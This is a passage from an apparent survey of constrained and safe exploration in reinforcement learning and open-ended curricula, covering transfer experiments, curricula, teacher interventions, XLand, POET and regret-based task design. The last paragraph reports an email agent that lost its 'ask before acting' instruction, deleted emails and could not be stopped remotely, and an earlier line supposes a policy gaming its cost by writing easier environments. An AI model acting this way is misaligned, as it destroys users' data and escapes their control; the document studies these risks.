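| Doggo, poles | Return 800, cost 1.8 | Return 877, cost 3.1 |
| Doggo, people | Return 965, cost 2.2 | Return 946, cost 3.9 |

Three of the four transferred robots stayed within the limit in a hallway they had never seen. The exception, Point among the poles, had a cost of 1,000, which means it was touching a pole at practically every step. Knight and Achiam had warned that a robot with no experience of round objects could get stuck between poles. Point's return was only 31% below that of a robot trained among poles, so return alone would not have shown how badly it failed. Doggo had also trained only among walls, yet it passed the same poles with a cost of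 3.1, so the change in obstacles was not enough to predict which robot would fail.

The costs among people are less reassuring than they look. People can fall onto the robot, so only its first contact with each person adds to the cost, by 1 unit. A cost of 5.5 therefore means that Point bumped into five or six people on an average trip.

The transferred robots also continued training in the new hallway. Doggo robots that had practiced among walls incurred much less total cost there than robots trained from scratch, and they earned a similar return. Knight and Achiam attribute this mostly to the similarity between the two hallways.

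Giving the robot its latest reward and cost as inputs at every step also helped. The robot learned to step back as soon as it incurred a cost, whereas a robot without these inputs could keep leaning against a wall. This skill is useful in an unfamiliar place, but only if something there measures the cost at every step.

### Starting easy, or starting without a limit

Tomilin and colleagues compared three ways of preparing an agent for Level 3, the hardest level of a CRAX task. The first trained a constrained agent on Level 3 throughout. The second used a *curriculum*, a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty, with a third of the steps spent on each level. The third spent half the steps training an ordinary PPO agent on Level 3 with no limit, then continued training its network with a constrained method.

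| Task | What makes Level 3 harder | Curriculum | No limit at first | Cost of PPO at Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | More hazards, smaller goals | No gain | No gain | 193 |
| Reach | More hazards | Gain, except with PPO-PID | Over the limit, except with FOCOPS | 106 |
| Pathway | Smaller gaps between hazards | Gain | Gain | 37 |
| Height | Lower ceiling | Gain | No gain | 54 |

The gains are relative to training on Level 3 throughout, and the last column comes from full-length PPO runs in the main comparison.

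The Height task resembles the Safety Gym test in which only the rules change. The humanoid always has to walk forward, but the ceiling drops from 1.30 meters to 1.15 and then to 1.00. The curriculum improved performance even though the agent had only a third as many steps under the lowest ceiling as it would have had without the curriculum. On this task, practice under a looser rule helped more than the same amount of practice under the strict one.

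On Pathway, agents that trained directly on Level 3 were too cautious. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was 14.8, well below the limit of 25. Agents that first learned to walk without a cost limit made better use of the cost they were allowed. This experiment comes close to testing one explanation for Doggo's failure in Safety Gym, that the penalty may have discouraged the robot from moving before it could walk well, and the result supports it. But the humanoid on Height gained nothing from learning to walk without a limit first, so an early penalty can't be the whole problem for every walking robot.

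The last column suggests one reason why starting without a limit helps on only some tasks. To meet the limit of 25, PPO's cost has to fall by about a third on Pathway but by three quarters on Reach. A walker that clips the edges of hazards may need only a small correction, while an arm that sweeps straight through them may have to relearn its movements. This is a guess based on only four tasks.

Two other studies relax the restriction early in training. *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2023) considers agents that face stricter constraints after deployment than during training. Its curriculum method produced policies with a higher return after deployment than policies trained only under the strict constraints. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) tightens the constraints gradually until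 they match the final requirement. Both are consistent with the earlier result on Push, where P3O earned more reward when its penalty grew slowly.

All these methods accept more harm during training in return for a better final policy, so they suit simulators better than real rooms.

### A teacher that catches the student

A designer can also loosen the restriction without allowing more accidents if something stops the agent before it does damage. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, compare this to teaching a child to ride a bicycle. Training wheels prevent falls, but a child who always uses them doesn't learn to balance.

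The method has a *student*, an ordinary constrained agent, and an automatic *teacher* with a fixed set of interventions. Each intervention consists of a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student from a trigger state to a safe one. If the trigger states completely surround the dangerous states, the teacher always intervenes before the student reaches danger.

Every rescue counts against a limit, so that the student doesn't come to rely on help. If the designer accepts an average of one failure per 20 episodes, the teacher requires rescues and failures together to average no more than that. Once the teacher is gone, each episode that would have included a rescue may end in failure instead, but the failure rate is still acceptable.

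The teacher also learns, and it doesn't need to know how to do the task. It tries a sequence of interventions on one student, measures how well that student performs at the end, and adjusts the sequence for the next student.

One test used a grid with a frozen lake, where the student slips sideways on 20% of its moves and has to reach a goal without falling in. If the teacher always sent students back to the start, they did not explore enough to reach the goal. If it moved them back only one step, they found the goal but stopped improving, because they could recover from mistakes in ways the real lake would not allow. After working with 30 students, the teacher found the best sequence, which was to move students back one step at first and later send them back to the start. Students with no teacher also learned sensible policies, but slowly and after thousands of failures.

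The other test was a simulated moon landing on rugged ground. The spacecraft observes its coordinates but not its distance from the ground. Two interventions, one with a narrow funnel and one with a wide one, catch the spacecraft when it leaves the funnel-shaped region above the landing pad.

| Teaching | Final return | Final failure rate | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 236.3 | 7.9% | 1,228.8 |
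| Narrow funnel only | 183.0 | 30.0% | 1.0 |
| Wide funnel only | 210.6 | 17.6% | 3.4 |
| Narrow funnel, then wide | 233.8 | 10.5% | 1.6 |

The results are averages over ten students. With the narrow funnel, students learned quickly but stopped improving early, apparently because it kept them out of large parts of the state space. The wide funnel left more of the space open but slowed learning. Used alone, the narrow funnel lowered the final return by 23% and the wide one by 11%. Using one after the other lowered it by only 1% and still prevented more than 99.8% of the failures during training.

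This is the clearest case in which restrictions made exploration far safer at almost no loss of return. However, the final policies were not safe without the teacher. About one landing in ten failed, slightly more than for students trained without one. Safety during training also depended on rescues that moved a falling spacecraft to a safe position and set its velocity to zero, which is possible in a simulator. Turchetta and colleagues mention stall prevention in aircraft as a real system that comes close, but many robots have nothing similar.

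The teaching sequence also worked for new students. With noisy sensors, students averaged 2.95 training failures with the teacher and 1,651.9 without. With a smaller network, they averaged 2.2 and 1,368.1. Final returns were slightly higher with the teacher in both cases. The experiments transferred a way of teaching one task to different learners, so they don't show whether a student that learned safely could stay cautious on a different task.

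### Choosing tasks that are safe to practice

A curriculum can give the agent safer tasks instead of restricting its actions. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão and colleagues, 2025) shows why an ordinary curriculum can give it less safe ones.

In one maze experiment, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach goals along the top. A hazardous area blocks the direct route, but a safe corridor runs around it on the right. CURROT, an ordinary curriculum method, starts with goals near the agent and moves them toward the top as the agent improves. It doesn't account for the hazard, so it moves the goals along the shortest path and places many of them inside the hazardous area. The agent can then either enter the hazard or stay out and fail the task, and neither teaches it to use the corridor.

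Koprulu and colleagues' method, SCG, chooses goals in three phases:

1. It favors goals that the agent reaches at **low cost**, until the typical cost is below a threshold.
2. It favors goals where the agent earns a **high return**, until the typical return is high enough.
3. It moves the goals **toward the final ones**, keeping to places where the agent is both safe and successful.

In the maze, this moves the goals along the bottom and up the corridor, so the agent learns the safe route in stages.

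The researchers compared SCG with other curricula in the maze and in two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, driving a car to a goal and pushing a box. Every agent learned with PPO-Lagrangian under a cost limit of zero. SCG was the only method whose final policies had zero cost and the highest median success rate in all three main tasks. On each task, it also had the fewest violations during training among the methods that met both criteria. CURROT reached every goal in the maze, but with many more violations during training.

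The limit here is zero, which leaves no safety margin, so the theoretical bounds on exact compliance don't give a finite number of episodes. The agents still learned to comply, but they broke the limit while learning, and Koprulu and colleagues offer no guarantee on how often that happens. SCG may also need several rounds to find safe tasks if the first ones are unsafe.

In the maze, agents trained only on the final goals had the fewest violations but did not learn the task reliably. They may have been too cautious to make progress. A low violation count can therefore make a failure to learn look like safety, as Doggo's low cost rate did in Safety Gym.

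Without its first phase, SCG had slightly more violations during training on the box-pushing task, and several of its final policies were unsafe. A version that went straight to the third phase had the most violations and was the only one that did not reach the highest median success rate. In this task, restricting the early tasks to safe ones improved both safety and learning.

Prioritized Level Replay, one of the weaker methods, favors tasks where the agent's predictions of future reward have been most wrong, since the agent probably has most to learn there. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) develops this approach into ways of generating new training environments indefinitely. In the maze, violations under Prioritized Level Replay rose very quickly, and its agents failed on the final goals. The test was not entirely fair, because the method assumes a list of separate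 levels and the maze has a continuous range of goals. But ignoring violations would be a problem with separate levels too, because a task beside a hazard can offer plenty to learn, and a method that measures only learning doesn't steer the agent away from it.

A person can also choose the order of tasks, as Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy did in HASARD (2025), a safety benchmark built on a first-person shooter game. Koprulu and colleagues cite it as showing the benefits of a handcrafted curriculum. In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão (2025) change the environment only slightly from one stage to the next, so that what the agent has learned still applies. They also extend their method to automate the curriculum. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) generates the training scenarios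 in an order meant to strengthen a probabilistic guarantee of safety.

### Learning caution before the task is known

In the other Safety Gym test, the rules stay the same while the task changes. SCG's moving goals are a mild version of this. In a stronger version, such as SWEET's reward-free exploration, the agent learns caution before it has any task.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) trains a *guide*, an agent that learns to explore safely without a reward. The guide trains in a controlled environment such as a laboratory, where it may violate the safety constraints but still receives the cost signal. Once the real task is revealed, violations are no longer acceptable. The guide then helps keep behavior safe while a second agent, the student, learns the task. This resembles skill discovery, in which an agent learns a range of behaviors without a task reward, but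 the guide has the narrower purpose of exploring safely.

A guide that learned on a dry laboratory floor may not be safe on a wet one. Zubia et al. (2024), in *Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances*, therefore disturb the guide's actions while it trains. If the robot sometimes moves further left than it intended, it has to learn to stay further from the vases. The aim is for the guide to stay safe even if the new environment responds to its actions in the worst way considered. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that their policies stayed safe after transfer to environments with changed dynamics.

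Preparing for the worst case lowers performance when conditions turn out to be better. A robot that allows for a very slippery floor will stay out of the narrow lane between the vases, even if the floor is dry. The student can recover the lost performance only if it is eventually free to depart from the guide.

*SPiDR* deals with the same problem for robots trained in a simulator and then used in the real world. It trains the agent in many randomly varied simulations and builds uncertainty about the real world into the safety constraint, much like SOOPER's uncertainty penalty.

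*Meta-learning* prepares an agent for a family of tasks, so that it needs little experience to learn a new one. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026), the tasks might differ in surface friction or in how stiffly a robot hand's joints move. The agent trains on many of them in a simulator, where constraint violations are allowed. It then has to improve its policy on an unseen task in the real world through safe exploration, with as few interactions as possible.

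These methods all separate a place where accidents are acceptable from one where they are not. If a robot has 2,000 accidents in the laboratory and none in the warehouse, safe transfer has worked as intended. The designer still needs a laboratory that is similar enough to the warehouse.

### What the designer fixed in advance

In all these experiments, a person decided beforehand which kinds of task could occur and what counted as harm. SCG could move a goal anywhere in the maze and change how close the agent had to get, but it could not add a new kind of object. The CRAX levels mainly changed one setting per task. Even the unseen tasks in meta-learning came from a family the designer had already described.

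The cost function was also fixed, and the simulator supplied its signal by recording every time Point touched a pole. The 2019 conjecture remains open because it concerns a cost function that the agent has to learn, for example from people's judgments. A direct test would be to train a cost function and a reward function on one task, then measure how often each scores behavior incorrectly on another.

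*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a designer's constraints may be incomplete from the start, and that a change in the environment can invalidate the relationship an agent has learned between its actions and their cost. It proposes a method that predicts the agent's future circumstances and generates constraints to suit them.

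An incomplete cost function could be especially harmful in a curriculum that uses cost to choose tasks. Suppose someone adds a hot stove to the room, but the cost function counts only broken vases. Goals beside the stove would have a cost of zero. A method that begins with the lowest-cost tasks could send the robot there first, when it is least able to steer.

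## Which results carry over to open-ended curricula

In the experiments so far, a person decided which tasks the agent could encounter. In an open-ended curriculum, an automatic process decides, based on how well the agent is doing. Results from constrained reinforcement learning carry over only where their assumptions still hold. Some of them do, but nearly every benchmark score assumes that return measures success, which is often untrue in an open-ended curriculum.

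### How tasks enter the curriculum

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world and the forerunner of the one in which AdA trained. A task in XLand consists of a landscape, a goal such as putting a black sphere on a red floor, and other players who may want something else. A generator proposes tasks, and the agent trains only on those that pass three tests. For each proposed task, the system runs ten episodes with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. Scores run from 0 to 900, and the paper gives these example thresholds:

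- The task is not **too easy**: the agent never scores above 450 in its ten episodes.
- The task is not **too hard**: the agent beats the control policy by more than 2 points in all ten.
- The task takes **some skill**: the control policy averages less than 5.

The thresholds also change during training. Many agents train side by side, each with its own thresholds. When one agent does at least as well as another across the whole range of validation tasks, and better somewhere in that range, the system replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changes the copy's thresholds. Over time the agents met stronger opponents and more competitive games, although nobody had programmed the curriculum to do this.

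*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a competition instead of tests. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a network called the *adversary* sets them. The *protagonist*, the agent the designer wants to train, and a second agent, the *antagonist*, then attempt the maze. The adversary's reward is the *regret*, the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

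The regret is 0 if no path leads to the goal and both agents score 0, or if the maze is trivial and both score 10. If the antagonist scores 9 and the protagonist 2, the regret is 7. The adversary therefore learns to build mazes that can be solved, but not yet by the protagonist, whereas an adversary rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would block every path. Once the protagonist catches up, the adversary has to find new mazes.

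*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) stores tasks with high regret and makes small edits to them to produce new ones. Many tasks in this curriculum therefore descend from earlier tasks that the agent could partly do. What the agent has learned so far limits which tasks it can get next, so restricting its early behavior can change the whole later curriculum.

Regret has two weaknesses as a guide for choosing training tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate it exactly in a complex environment, because that would require the best policy. The paper instead favors levels that the agent solves sometimes but has not mastered. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) add that regret can favor tasks that are merely random. If a task gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal chance, the best known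 return stays 5 points above the average, even though there is nothing to learn. Their method looks for tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, then asks a language model which of them a person would find interesting. This cuts the chance of choosing a boring task to a thousandth.

Newer systems leave more of the design to models. *SPADE* (2026) reports that the agent SIMA 2 learns new skills in 3D worlds, some of which a model generates. It also reports that other large models set SIMA 2's tasks and rewards. SPADE itself goes further and has a single policy write its own environments. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates tasks that require an AI system to discover better machine learning algorithms.

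### Six premises

The results on constrained learning rest on six premises, which fail to different degrees.

| Premise | In an open-ended curriculum | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed reward | Holds on each task, not across tasks | A single best permitted policy and a single right multiplier |
| A cost function that covers every task | Can fail whenever a new kind of object appears | Any conclusion about harm, as opposed to counted cost |
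| A known limit | The designer can set one, but it means something different on each task | Comparisons between methods at an equal level of safety |
| A safe baseline policy | Holds where standing still is safe | Safety from the first episode |
| A positive safety margin | Holds where some policy has almost no cost | Finite bounds on the number of episodes |
| Return as the measure of success | Fails if the aim is variety or later ability | Benchmark estimates of what safety costs |

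*Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) describes open-ended reinforcement learning as having no final objective set in advance. Every XLand task still has its own reward, so the earlier results, which assume a fixed reward, apply while the agent trains on that task. Across tasks, the first problem is the Lagrange multiplier, because reward scales differ. With a multiplier of 5, an agent will take almost any risk on a task with rewards of up to 900 points and none on a task with rewards of up to 4. The rescaling that Stooke and colleagues used would have to be done separately for each task.

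The proof that the duality gap is zero also requires every policy to face the same starting states, but in XLand the tasks depend on the agent. If an agent follows one policy in half of its episodes and a second policy in the rest, the filter may accept different tasks than it would for either policy alone, so the agent's visit frequencies need not be the average of the two policies' frequencies. The theorem applies again during any period in which the designer keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

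SWEET, the method that explores safely before it knows the reward, comes closest to fitting a curriculum. Its guarantee covers any later reward, but only in the environment the agent explored. It would apply if a curriculum kept moving the goal around one room, but not once the curriculum changed the room.

An open-ended curriculum needs a cost function that covers every task. The final XLand agents each trained on about 3.4 million different tasks, too many for anyone to check a cost function against by hand. A rule against striking people may well apply to all of them, as Ray and colleagues expected, but a list of fragile objects will not. A designer who uses a large model to write tasks and rewards may have it write the cost function too. One misconception could then produce both a dangerous task and a cost function that misses the danger. A policy that writes its own environments could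 also reduce its cost by writing ones in which less counts as harm.

*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) raises a similar concern about future systems that extend their own criteria for judging results. It argues that the mechanism that would make such a system open-ended would also make it hard to constrain, and calls for outside validation and limits on self-modification from the start. The guarantees on violations still hold for whatever the cost function counts, but that count becomes a poorer measure of harm as the tasks move away from those the designer had in mind.

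A cost limit set in advance may not suit every task in an open-ended curriculum. An average cost of 25 per episode is generous for a robot sorting cutlery and strict for one crossing a crowded hall. If the limit applies to the average over all tasks, the agent can also concentrate its unsafe behavior in a few of them. With 100 equally common tasks of 1,000 steps each and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, it could act unsafely at every step of two tasks and half the steps of a third, and still meet the limit. A designer could instead limit the cost on the worst tenth of tasks, a version of conditional value at risk with tasks in place of episodes.

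Unlike a fixed penalty, a limit at least doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. This independence matters more in a curriculum, where the reward keeps changing.

The guarantees of SOOPER and SWEET depend on having a safe baseline policy. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot can always stay safe by doing nothing. Doing nothing isn't safe on a slope, in traffic or among other players who may run into the robot, so someone would have to obtain a safe policy for each new kind of environment. The automatic teacher that Turchetta and colleagues designed requires less, but it still needs a separate set of trigger states for each new danger.

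The premise of a positive safety margin often holds, because the margin equals the limit if standing still incurs no cost. It can fail when some cost is unavoidable, for example because the task starts inside a hazard zone. With a limit of 25 and an unavoidable cost of 24, the margin shrinks from 25 to 1, and the theoretical number of episodes needed for exact compliance grows by a factor of 625. With an unavoidable cost of 26, no policy can meet the limit. An ordinary Lagrangian method would then keep raising its multiplier until the task ended and carry it into the next task, where the agent might be too cautious to learn anything.

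### When the aim is variety

XLand's designers rejected average return as a measure of success because the best possible scores differ greatly between tasks. A few high-scoring tasks would dominate the average, which could hide complete failure on many others. Instead, they divided the agent's score on each game by the best score that any mixture of known agents achieved, then looked at the whole distribution of results. The reference score for later training could rise whenever training produced a better agent. Under a measure like this, a statement such as "the constraint reduced return by 5%" has no fixed meaning.

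They also tracked *participation*, the share of tasks on which the agent gets any reward. After two generations of training, the best agent had a participation of 91%, but its score at the 10th percentile of tasks was 23% of the reference. By the fifth generation, participation was 95% and the 10th-percentile score was 82%. An agent can therefore earn some reward on nearly every task long before it does well on most of them, and a constraint could affect participation without affecting how well the agent scores, or vice versa.

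The early generations had high participation partly because of an unusual reward. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that changed something in the world risked losing reward it was already getting, which discouraged it from touching anything. The designers rewarded it for reaching a goal, then for undoing the goal, then for reaching it again. Removing this scheme lowered participation considerably. This suggests that making an agent reluctant to disturb things can reduce the range of what it learns, although no safety rule was involved here.

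*Constrained Novelty Search*, by Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, measured how a hard ban affects a search for variety. The search used *novelty search*, an evolutionary method that selects candidates for being different from earlier ones rather than for high scores. The candidates were strategy game maps, permitted only if a path connected every base to every other base and to every resource. Only about 10 in a million random large maps met this rule, compared with 30,000 in a million small ones.

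One version of the search gave a score of zero to every map that broke the rule. Another kept these maps in a separate population and selected the ones closest to following the rule, so that their descendants might follow it. Each version ran 50 times.

| Maps and how the search made new ones | Ban: runs that found a permitted map | Ban: variety | Separate population: runs | Separate population: variety |
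|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, combining two maps | 50 | 0.402 | 50 | 0.467 |
| Large, combining two maps | 7 | 0.176 | 50 | 0.361 |
| Small, altering one map | 50 | 0.577 | 50 | 0.603 |
| Large, altering one map | 50 | 0.540 | 50 | 0.544 |

Here, variety means the average share of squares on which two permitted maps differ. On large maps, the ban made the search fail in 43 of 50 runs when the search combined maps, but in none when it altered them one at a time. Whether the search failed therefore depended more on how it produced new maps than on the ban itself.

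Much of the failure on large maps came from starting without a permitted map. When every map in the population scores zero, selection can't favor any of them and the search is random. The usual remedy is to supply one permitted map at the start, which plays the same role as a safe baseline policy. But on small maps, the ban reduced variety even where permitted maps were easy to find, by 14% when the search combined maps and by 4% when it altered them. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) gives a likely reason, which is that letting offspring move between the two populations makes it easier to find stepping stones to good solutions.

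Restricting exploration can also help a search. Liapis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used novelty search to find a way out of a maze with no exterior walls. Unrestricted search explored the space outside the maze, and a version that discarded attempts that went there did better.

These results transfer only partly to safe exploration, because the separate population works by producing and examining forbidden candidates. A designer can keep as many unplayable maps as are useful because they harm nobody, but a robot would have to crash to keep crashes as stepping stones, which would break the rule it was meant to follow.

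### A chain of discoveries

Suppose a discovery takes 50 visits to a state, and each visit has a cost of 1. An unrestricted agent that visits the state once per episode makes the discovery in 50 episodes. If the agent's average cost per episode is limited to 0.02, it can visit only once every 50 episodes, so it needs 2,500. Under a hard ban, it never makes the discovery. In general, *n* visits of cost *c* take *nc/d* episodes under an average limit *d* that is below *c*. This is the same dilution as in the coin-toss argument for reward-free exploration.

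Now suppose that each discovery makes the next one possible, and that each takes the limited agent 50 times as many episodes as the unrestricted agent. In 5,000 episodes, the unrestricted agent makes 100 discoveries and the limited agent makes two.

If every step is risky, the order makes no difference, because a limit of 0.02 per episode allows only 100 visits over 5,000 episodes, however the agent distributes them. The order matters when most steps are safe. In the next table, only the third of ten discoveries is risky.

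| | No constraint | Limit of 0.02 | Hard ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate discoveries | 500 episodes | 2,500 episodes | 9 of 10, ever |
| Ten discoveries in a chain | 500 episodes | 2,950 episodes | 2 of 10, ever |

When the discoveries are separate, the agent can make the nine safe ones while it waits for its next permitted visit. In a chain, it has nothing else to work on, so the waiting time is lost. The average limit slows learning, but the ban has a much larger effect. It removes one discovery if they are separate and eight if they form a chain, because the agent cannot reach the seven safe discoveries that come after the banned one.

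These numbers hold only if there is no other way to make the third discovery. If a safe detour takes 200 episodes, both the limit and the ban delay the agent by only 150 episodes. A model of the environment could also reduce the number of visits the agent needs. If the agent needed 5 visits instead of 50, the discovery would take 250 episodes under the limit. The effect in practice depends partly on how often real curricula contain a risky step with no substitute.

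Some environments contain such steps by design. Zhang and colleagues tested their method in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, where the agent has to complete some tasks, often many times, before others become possible. A ban on one basic resource would prevent the agent from making anything that requires it. But the researchers removed hunger and enemies to focus the agent on gathering and crafting, so their results don't show how danger affects progress through the tasks.

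POET, an earlier open-ended system, provides indirect evidence of stepping stones. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, creates new courses by altering old ones, and regularly tests walkers from one course on another. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) compared this with a curriculum that led directly toward one of POET's own finished courses. The direct curriculum often solved the easiest group of courses but failed on the two harder groups, all of which POET had solved. *Enhanced POET* (2020) found the same result with an improved version of the system.

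Walkers on the hard courses therefore benefited from practice that did not obviously lead to those courses, and a designer who allowed only steps with a clear purpose might have excluded it. But neither study shows how easily POET would have found a different route. One test would be to forbid a random tenth of the intermediate courses and count how many hard courses the walkers still solved. A drop of about a tenth would suggest that the intermediate courses are largely replaceable, while a much larger drop would suggest that the walkers depend on a particular sequence of them.

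### Restricting the tasks instead of the agent

A designer who worries about water can forbid the agent to enter it or stop the generator from creating tasks with water. An agent that is forbidden to enter water still meets it and has to learn to stay out, which may involve accidents. If the generator never creates water, the agent avoids those accidents but learns nothing about water. If it meets a pond later, it may do as badly as the robot that trained only among walls and then got stuck against poles.

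*It Takes Four to Tango* (2022), which lets several agents generate goals for one another, suggests that designers steer this process toward safe behavior by restricting the space of possible goals. Its experiments were only in simulation. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* puts a probabilistic safety constraint on the internal description from which its generator produces training scenarios. Such restrictions are easy to write for a generator with a few named parameters, where the designer can remove the one that controls water, for example, but much harder to write for a model that produces whole environments as programs.

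Restricting the tasks can slow an open-ended process even if the agent's actions are unrestricted. The original POET could build courses only from a few types of obstacle with regular shapes. *Enhanced POET* measured progress by counting new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when they appeared and that some walker eventually solved. This count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds with the original set of obstacles, because POET was running out of new courses. It kept rising with a richer way of describing terrain. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues more generally that agents hit a "learning wall" when the supply of challenges is finite.

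These curricula depend on other restrictions on tasks. XLand uses three tests to reject many tasks, and agents trained without them got a reward on considerably fewer test tasks. A task filter reduces progress only if it removes tasks the agent would have learned from. A safety filter may or may not reduce progress, since some dangerous tasks would teach the agent nothing and others would teach it caution.

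The two kinds of restriction can also work against each other. Suppose the protagonist in regret-based design must stay out of hazard zones but the antagonist may enter them. If the adversary builds a maze whose only path runs through a hazard zone, the antagonist scores 10 and the protagonist scores 0, so the regret stays at 10 however well the protagonist learns. The adversary is then rewarded most for tasks that only an unsafe agent can solve. If the antagonist has to follow the same rule, both score 0 on this maze and the adversary gets no reward for it. A designer who adds a safety rule to the protagonist therefore has to add it to the agent it is compared with as well.

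The common objectives for task generators have no separate term for cost. *DiscoGen* lists learnability, regret, and a related measure of errors in predicted reward, all of which depend on how the agent performs. The curriculum method SCG, which looked for low-cost tasks first, shows that adding a cost term is possible, at least when the designer already has a reliable cost function.

Restrictions can also apply to systems that rewrite parts of themselves. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes two examples. MermaidFlow changes how an agent organizes its work, but only in ways that leave a well-formed, runnable plan. SEVerA generates programs and lets further learning build only on those formally proven to have specified properties. As with a cost function, the protection covers only the properties that someone specified.

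### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that control and creativity conflict more deeply in open-ended search than in ordinary training. A designer can reward an image classifier directly for accuracy, but can only set up incentives that might lead an open-ended process to produce something new. Their main example is evolution, which favored survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. Any safety rule given to an open-ended process likewise has only an indirect influence on what it eventually produces.

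Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and some of what they share is dangerous. In the other, a central agency decides what everyone works on, and progress suffers. The researchers don't claim to know the best arrangement between these two extremes. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, which suggests that people can steer an evolved system. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage and failed to control the pest.

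Their most useful proposal for measuring the conflict is a benchmark for *selective discovery*. In its simplest form, a search must find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This would measure how much variety is lost when a rule can never be broken, whereas Safety Gym measures the loss of return when a limit only has to hold on average.

Sheth and colleagues go further, arguing that an open-ended system cannot maximize safety, speed and novelty at once, and that improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. The chain of discoveries fits this claim, because the agent can stay within its limit only by taking longer or finding less. But the claim is too strong as a general law, since SCG and the automatic teacher both reduced accidents and improved learning compared with weaker curricula. A trade-off is unavoidable only once the designer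 has removed the inefficiencies that harm both safety and learning, and the benchmark results suggest that many remain.

They want constraints that shape exploration without fixing its goal, with stricter ones where failures would be severe or irreversible, and don't conclude that designers should restrict open-ended systems across the board. One proposal is to keep new behavior close to behavior already known to be safe. Another is to limit how much more complex each new product may be than the last, so that people can keep up with checking them. A third is a short list of rules that always apply.

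Like SafeOpt, the distance rule cannot reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. A complexity budget avoids this problem because it slows the search without closing off any direction, much as an average limit does. It is also unclear how to measure the distance between two behaviors in an open-ended search when one is of a kind nobody has seen before.

Sheth and colleagues also argue that a safe system may not stay safe. The products of an open-ended system by definition become harder to predict, so judging today's products acceptable tells an evaluator little about later ones. On this view, even a perfectly measured violation rate on early tasks would not guarantee safety on later ones. This seems right when the tasks change in kind, but the evidence from transfer experiments is more encouraging when a curriculum only rearranges familiar objects.

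The main reply to all of this is that nobody needs to limit exploration in a simulator. Jiang gives the cost and danger of real-world experience as a reason for training in simulation. XLand, POET and the regret-based mazes exist only in software, where an agent can make its 50 visits to a costly state in 50 episodes without hurting anyone. The designer then has to constrain only the policy deployed outside the simulator. This reply holds for these systems, and the losses in the chain example disappear completely.

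The finished policy remains a problem. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks of open-ended search to come from agents that fail when they move from simulation to reality. Real-world tests are expensive because someone would have to build each obstacle course by hand, so they suggest training in a rough simulator and testing in a more accurate one, for example by changing some of the physical constants in POET's obstacle courses. An agent that learned without any limits would also have to become cautious afterwards, which worked well on only some tasks in the CRAX experiments.

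The reply doesn't cover agents that keep learning while people use them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) surveys agents built on language models that update their own memory, tools or skills, and concludes that adaptation itself can make an agent more or less safe. Sheth and colleagues describe an agent that was managing a real email inbox and had been told to ask before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software compressed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent carried on with its task and began deleting emails, and its user could not stop it remotely.
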